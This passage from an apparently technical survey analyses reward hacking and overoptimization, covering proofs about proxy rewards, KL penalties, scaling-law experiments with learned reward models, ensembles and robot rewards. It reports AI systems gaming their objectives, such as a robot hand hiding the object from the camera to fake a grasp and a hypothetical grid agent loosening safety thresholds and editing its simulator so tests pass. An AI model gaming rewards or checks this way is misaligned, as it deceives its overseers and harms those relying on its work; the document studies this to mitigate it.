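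Methods that use uncertainty estimates during training need similar assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a range of plausible rewards, so training can give less weight to responses with a wide range. Its analysis of how often the range contains the true reward assumes that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A policy that changes during training breaks this assumption, because its later responses differ systematically from its earlier ones.

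*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when human ratings vary. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated tasks with artificial raters. The paper explicitly assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. The feeding robot's reward could violate this assumption. If every estimate relied on the signed position of the spoon, all of them would be high when the spoon was behind the head, so they would show little disagreement despite the large error.

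Tien and colleagues tried penalizing policies directly for leaving the training data, using a second network trained to distinguish each policy's behavior from the behavior in the data. The policies performed even worse, because they could exploit the second network's errors as well.

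## Why a small error in an objective can change the best behavior completely

A small error in a score can cause a large loss in true value. Suppose an agent chooses whichever of two policies has the higher proxy score. Policy A has a proxy score of 1.00 and a true value of 1. Policy B has a proxy score of 0.99 and a true value of −10. The agent picks A. If a slight change in the world or in the reward model's training data raises B's proxy score by 0.02, the agent picks B instead, and the true value falls by 11.

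The jump comes from choosing the maximum, so it happens whether a program or a neural network computes the proxy, and whether the extra 0.02 arrives all at once or gradually. Xu (2025) proves a general version in *The Policy Cliff*. If every reward changes by at most 0.02, the best achievable total changes by at most 0.02/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best choice. The best policy is stable where a single action is clearly ahead. In the example, B has to gain more than 0.01 to overtake A.

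Ties are common in language-model training because many different texts lead to the same correct answer. If a reward counts only correctness, a designer can add a very small length penalty so that only the shortest correct answers are optimal. Xu treats this as the same kind of jump, in a direction the designer wants.

### How hard the optimizer pushes

Training rarely goes all the way to the maximum, partly because of the usual penalty on KL divergence. Let β be the weight of that penalty. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

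$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each behavior keeps its starting probability, reweighted by an exponential of its reward. The proof takes one line. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

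If the starting policy chooses A and B equally often, the extra 0.02 has these effects:

| β | B's share before | B's share after | True value before | True value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.75% | 50.25% | −4.47 | −4.53 |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% | −1.96 | −7.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 1.00 | −10.00 |

The same proxy error hardly matters at β = 1 but reverses the agent's behavior at β = 0.001. How abruptly a system fails therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the objective. This is consistent with the sharp changes Pan and colleagues saw as they enlarged their networks. The error affects a weak optimizer less, but a weak optimizer can still perform poorly. At β = 1, the true value is poor in both columns because the starting policy already chose B half the time.

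B's share after the change also depends on the starting shares. If B starts at one in a million, it ends at only about 2% when β = 0.001, but halving β again raises that to 99.8%.

Xu gives a limit on such shifts for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly. If all options start with equal probability, the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty. For a single decision, the probabilities shift by at most the change in reward divided by twice the bonus's weight. In the example, a weight of 1 gives a limit of one percentage point, and the actual shift is half a point. With a weight of 0.001, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the shift at all.

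Some developers periodically reset the penalty so that it measures divergence from the current policy instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this at weight β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at 0.01 would turn the middle row of the table into the bottom one. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. Theory and experiment can differ because the formula describes the policy that training would reach if it fully optimized the objective, and real training can stop elsewhere.

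### Corners

The jump from A to B has a counterpart in real tasks, which involve many decisions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

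A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the corner farthest along it. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner best. But if the direction becomes perpendicular to an edge from that corner, the corners at both ends of the edge tie, and turning it any further makes the other corner the best policy.

The same picture explains why training on a proxy often helps at first. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

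Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by blending a true reward with a random one to create proxies, then optimizing those proxies in grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on their choice of environments and proxies, so it can't be applied to rewards that people write or networks learn.

They also derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that angle is 20 degrees and a face has turned the climb 75 degrees away from the proxy's direction, the true reward could be 95 degrees away from the direction of travel. The true reward could then be falling, so training should stop. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer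 underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that training will stop before the true reward falls.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its value while lowering the true value. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no change that raises the proxy lowers the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.

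The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the useless case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can choose any random policy can make that change. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still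 possible among them. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It covers both coded and learned proxies. It is also very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the bad change. Skalse and colleagues stress that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking."

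Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, usually the starting one. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which is a catastrophic failure as this report uses the term. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

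Pan and colleagues found that a strong correlation between proxy and true value gives little protection. Suppose the starting policy does nothing half the time, which has a proxy score and true value of 0. It chooses A 49.9% of the time and B, whose proxy score is now 1.01, 0.1% of the time. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.81, and the starting policy's average true value is 0.49. The policy that maximizes the proxy still always chooses B, which has a true value of −10.

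### What the objective leaves out

These results show that a loss is possible, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it is certain. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes, so the robot eventually takes resources from the rest.

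Suppose a website's owner values ad revenue x and content diversity y, each worth less and less as there is more of it, and the two trade off one for one:

$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}, \qquad x + y \le 0$$

The system's proxy counts only revenue.

| Revenue x | Diversity y | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

The true value improves until the two attributes are in balance, and then falls without limit, with no jump anywhere.

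Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy of this type eventually pushes true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the example, can meet this condition. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If diversity could not go below −2, the loss would stop at −7.5. The proof applies whether a programmer forgot to include the attribute or a network never received it as an input, as with the feeding robot's reward model, which had no information about the food.

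The losses are avoidable if the robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or if a person keeps updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. With these updates, small steps improve the true value, provided the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. These guarantees also assume that preferences are smooth with diminishing returns, and that the person knows which attributes currently matter most.

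### Where the kind of score matters

The theorems so far take the proxy's values as given, so they hold whether the proxy is a program or a network. Other results depend on how the designer obtained the scores or what range of scores is possible.

The first concerns rewards estimated from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between a reward model's average error on test data and its regret, which is how much true value the resulting policy loses compared with the best one. If the data cover every situation, a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Suppose B makes up one in 10,000 test cases and the network scores it 1.01 instead of −10, with no other mistakes. The average error is only 0.0011, but the proxy's best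 policy is B. Ruling this out would require a lower test error, and the required error shrinks as B becomes rarer. The paper shows that high regret also remains possible when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. A hand-coded reward can have the same rare error, but its author usually has no test error to rely on.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the true reward rises slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the starting policy does, however accurate the model is. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

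In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true value plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control when it can be enormous. That depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can exploit it by behaving almost exactly as before but, once in t attempts, producing something that scores above t. This raises its average score by about 1 or more, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

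| Extreme score t | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true value is hardly better than that policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but do not claim that training would find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

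Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for texts with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is less well supported than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Because other researchers have measured overoptimization with learned reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice.

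A bounded reward rules out heavy tails. A program that returns 0 or 1 is bounded, and so is a network whose output is limited to that range, but a program that rewards an agent with its trading profit is not. Limiting the reward causes a problem when the true value is heavy-tailed, because a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the risk of a huge loss. A bound also doesn't help with A and B, whose scores differ by a hundredth.

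In the KL formula, a pass-or-fail checker multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline for language models trained against programs that accept some wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 8% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 2% of the time, and gives rejected answers the rest of the time. The ratio of right to wrong among accepted answers stays at four to one, however low β is. If a judge with graded scores rated the wrong answer just 0.02 higher than the right one, the ratio of wrong to right would grow by a factor of about 485 million at β = 0.001.

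Actual training differs from this baseline. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer for each. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer differed from problem to problem, and 16.0% on average when it was the same for all 64. Results in the second case ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, but at a learning rate three times higher, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

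The checker made the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the mistakes interacted differently with the network's shared weights. Each problem on which the checker accepted a wrong answer made the network more likely to give that answer on every problem, and each problem on which the checker rejected it made the network less likely to. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the mistake no longer mattered.

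### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In their example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

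The argument rests on these premises:

1. The objective scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them.
2. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
3. The agent then knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score.
4. The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.
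5. A policy chosen without any information is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. Maximizing an arbitrary objective is much worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit it.

Catastrophe means an average true value below some threshold T that lies between the two cases in the last premise. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

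$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[\,T \log_2 \frac{T}{m} + (1-T)\log_2 \frac{1-T}{1-m}\right]$$

Here m is the average true value from maximizing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. The bracketed term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs roughly a million alternatives, because most safe outcomes will be unreachable.

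The bound applies to coded and learned objectives in the same way, because lines of code and human comparisons both count as information from the designer.

Whether the amount is prohibitive depends on the values of T, m and p. With T = 0.5 and m = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits, so even if p is one in a million, the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get a far higher figure. They estimate that a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes to specify, and multiply that by millions or billions of alternatives. But the bracket measures how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, which takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be that rare if one counts every possible record of the future, since nearly all of those records are noise.

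The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. It means that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of any other, whereas a rule such as "keep the safety thresholds where they are" covers many futures. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share one value, with the values of different groups unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. That seems less plausible for broad groups. If "the grid runs much as it did last year" is a single group that an agent can reach in almost any environment, p is close to 1 and the multiplier disappears.

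Designers can avoid the second premise, and the paper recommends updating the objective as the agent works. The theorem is also about averages over many possible preferences and environments, so it can't establish that any particular objective is unsafe.

Relaxing the third premise gives a more hopeful result. Marklund and colleagues model limited capability as a KL penalty that holds the agent near the best uninformed policies. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some strength of optimization does better than those policies. The only additional requirements are a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. The three-option example, with B at 0.1% of the starting policy, behaves in a similar way:

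| β | B's share | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.01 | −9.76 |

Moderate optimization doubles the true value, but much stronger optimization destroys it. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but does not show how to find it. Someone who sees only the proxy score has no reason to stop at 0.1, because the score never falls.

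## Measured decline under optimization of a learned reward

Researchers can observe true value falling as a proxy score rises only if they can measure both. They can do this in video games, where the game's own score can serve as the true objective. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward kept rising while their game score fell sharply.

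Agents had no lasting problem of this kind when the reward model kept receiving new comparisons during their training. Once an exploit became common, it showed up in the clips, and the new labels trained the reward model to score it lower. The game score still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

### A network in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the decline depends on the amount of optimization. They studied language models, which have no game score, and collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much. They therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in place of people and treated its score as the true objective. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then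 trained and tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

They optimized the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy doesn't change, but the distribution of selected responses differs from the policy's own, with a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty.

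Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score over the starting policy closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It is back to zero at d = α/β, exactly twice as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

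| Distance d | KL divergence | Responses per prompt (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 196 billion | −1.25 |

Beyond d = 4, the selected responses are worse than the starting policy's, so the failure is catastrophic, but the curve has no jump. With these constants, most people would also stop long before they lost the whole gain, because sampling would take too much compute.

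For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.72 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and disappears when d is 7.39. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

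Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. They advise against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much farther from the starting policy for the same gain. The two methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

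### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest drop in β changes the peak considerably. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

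More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

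A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement and raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but it did not change the gold score at that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Some of the shortfall in gold score is just the effect of selecting on a noisy measurement. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Picking responses whose proxy score is above average by some amount then raises the gold score by this fraction of it:

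$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variance, the policy gets half the improvement that the proxy predicts. This fraction stays constant as optimization continues, so the gold score would never fall, as in Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might keep rewarding longer responses well past the point where length helps.

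Fresh comparisons should delay the downturn, as they did in the Atari games. If developers split training into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add across rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes repeated retraining as slowing overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

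### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, the reward is the penalty weight, here called b, times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made the response. Putting this into the usual loss for comparisons gives

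$$-\log \sigma\left(b \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w)} - b\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l)}\right)$$

where w and l are again the chosen and rejected responses. The policy is now its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, tried seven weights for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved farther from the starting model. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

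Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the data support a smooth rise and fall but don't determine the curve's exact shape.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to decline. Here a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so this result is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiments.

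The decline occurs even though this kind of training never queries a reward model about new responses. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the comparisons only partly determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. If the starting policy was equally likely to give the first two, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy is also equally likely to give them, regardless of how often it gives the third. A policy that gives the responses 50%, 50% and 0% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98% of the time. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

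### Is the decline really smooth?

These curves are the best evidence for one part of the common view, that learned rewards drift gradually. But they are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts look different. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n sampling picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Picked answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
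|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A leaking pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is first selected at n = 10 and has been replaced by n = 30. Best-of-n sampling always changes its output abruptly like this, because a new highest-scoring sample completely replaces the previous one. If 1,000 prompts each lose a point at a different n, the average falls in steps of a thousandth of a point and looks smooth, but the answer to a single user's question loses the whole point at once.

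Averages can also hide a failure that affects only some behavior. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing mean scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose overall success rose while one specific failure became more common.

The table also shows an error by the gold model, which scores the pothole above the sponge. Gold scores show only where the proxy differs from the gold model, and both may differ from what people want. Even so, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies relied on such a stand-in for human judgment, because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

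A model that stands in for human judges can understate the decline. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) graded the same policies with a network trained on the same human preferences as the proxies and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. PaLM 2's grades showed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

None of these studies put a coded proxy through the same procedure, so they can't show that learned rewards decline more smoothly than programs do. Best-of-n sampling would suit such a comparison, and for a pass-or-fail checker the result is easy to calculate. Take again the model with 8% correct answers and 2% wrong ones that the checker accepts. If best-of-n picks at random among accepted answers, the chance of a correct one is

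$$0.8\,\big(1 - 0.9^n\big)$$

This is 8% for one sample, 52% for ten and almost 80% for fifty. It levels off at 80% and never falls, because all accepted answers score the same. A program with graded scores, such as one that gives points for length, could make the true value rise and then fall, as it does with the learned proxies. In this procedure, whether the true value eventually falls depends on how finely the proxy ranks responses as well as on whether the proxy was coded or learned.

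### How far ensembles help

If one reward model has a loophole, others may not share it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose a bad response deserves a score of 0 and a fooled model gives it 5. With a penalty of half the variance, the combined scores are:

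| | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fooled | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| All five fooled | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, deliberately mislabeled 25% of the data to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

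Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time.

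Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked best. On one summarization task, the larger evaluator preferred the best-of-64 summaries to those of the starting policy 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% with one model.

No ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

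### Larger models and static tests

The newer studies use much larger gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters to study something that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly, the effect of the number of comparisons M. They prove a limit on the gain in gold score in a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed:

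$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ, so five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The same formula suggests how far to optimize, because the ceiling stops rising once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), which is 7.1 in the first case and 13.3 in the second.

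In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the highest gold score did grow roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies, so the slow growth is still untested in reinforcement learning.

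The evidence that policy size matters little came from only two sizes, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested four, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. Their proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, and the gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters. With a proxy that reasoned before answering, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and the next largest around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. Larger policies may exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner. But the pattern did not appear with a proxy that answered immediately, and this comparison uses training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence.

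A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to whether training on it will lead to such a decline, as it was for the simulated robots that reached, fed and scratched. Among models of one size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear link between how accurately a policy's built-in reward ranked responses and the quality of the policy's own responses.

In the creative-writing experiments, more accurate proxies often trained worse policies. Proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of human-written stories than proxies that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate-answer proxies reached a higher peak gold-judge score. Training a proxy for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. A version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version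 that was 82.3% accurate.

The reversal may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also answered without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare the best policies from two of the settings. It rated those trained with the immediate-answer proxies higher in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result. A high gold score also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-scoring policy began with the same line.

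## Coded and learned rewards compared on robots

In 2017, the method that Christiano and colleagues used for backflips failed on another simulated task, in which a robot hand had to grasp an object and people compared short clips of its attempts. The hand learned to block the camera's line of sight to the object, which made it look on video as if it had a grip when it did not. The raters preferred these clips, so the reward model learned to reward the behavior. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A program that checked whether the fingers were touching the object would not have rewarded this behavior. Contacts can be computed exactly in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to find a way to measure them.

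Newer reward models still depend on the camera view. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 visual evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and labeled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. Nearly every evaluator did worse when the view hid needed evidence, and none had a way to report that the view was inadequate. The five models with separate inputs for several cameras all did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good main view alone.

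### What each reward has to measure

In one simulated task in *CriticHack*, a robot arm must stack a cube on a wooden block, and a program checks whether it has succeeded. The cube must be within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height, and tilted by no more than 20 degrees. For the last three control steps, it must also touch the block but not the gripper. The simulator stores all of these quantities, but a physical robot has to get them from cameras, markers or touch sensors, any of which can be wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, note that most systems in which language models design rewards or write reward code assume information of this kind, which is often unavailable on real robots.

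The paper's own reward model, also called Robometer, needs only a video and a written instruction. It starts from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, and learns from more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T, so the network learns to treat later frames as closer to completion. Failed attempts have no progress labels, so the network learns from them by ranking a success above a failure at the same task. The training data also includes clips played backwards to imitate lost progress and videos paired with the wrong instruction. These examples replace a program's measurements, so the reward depends on which failures they include.

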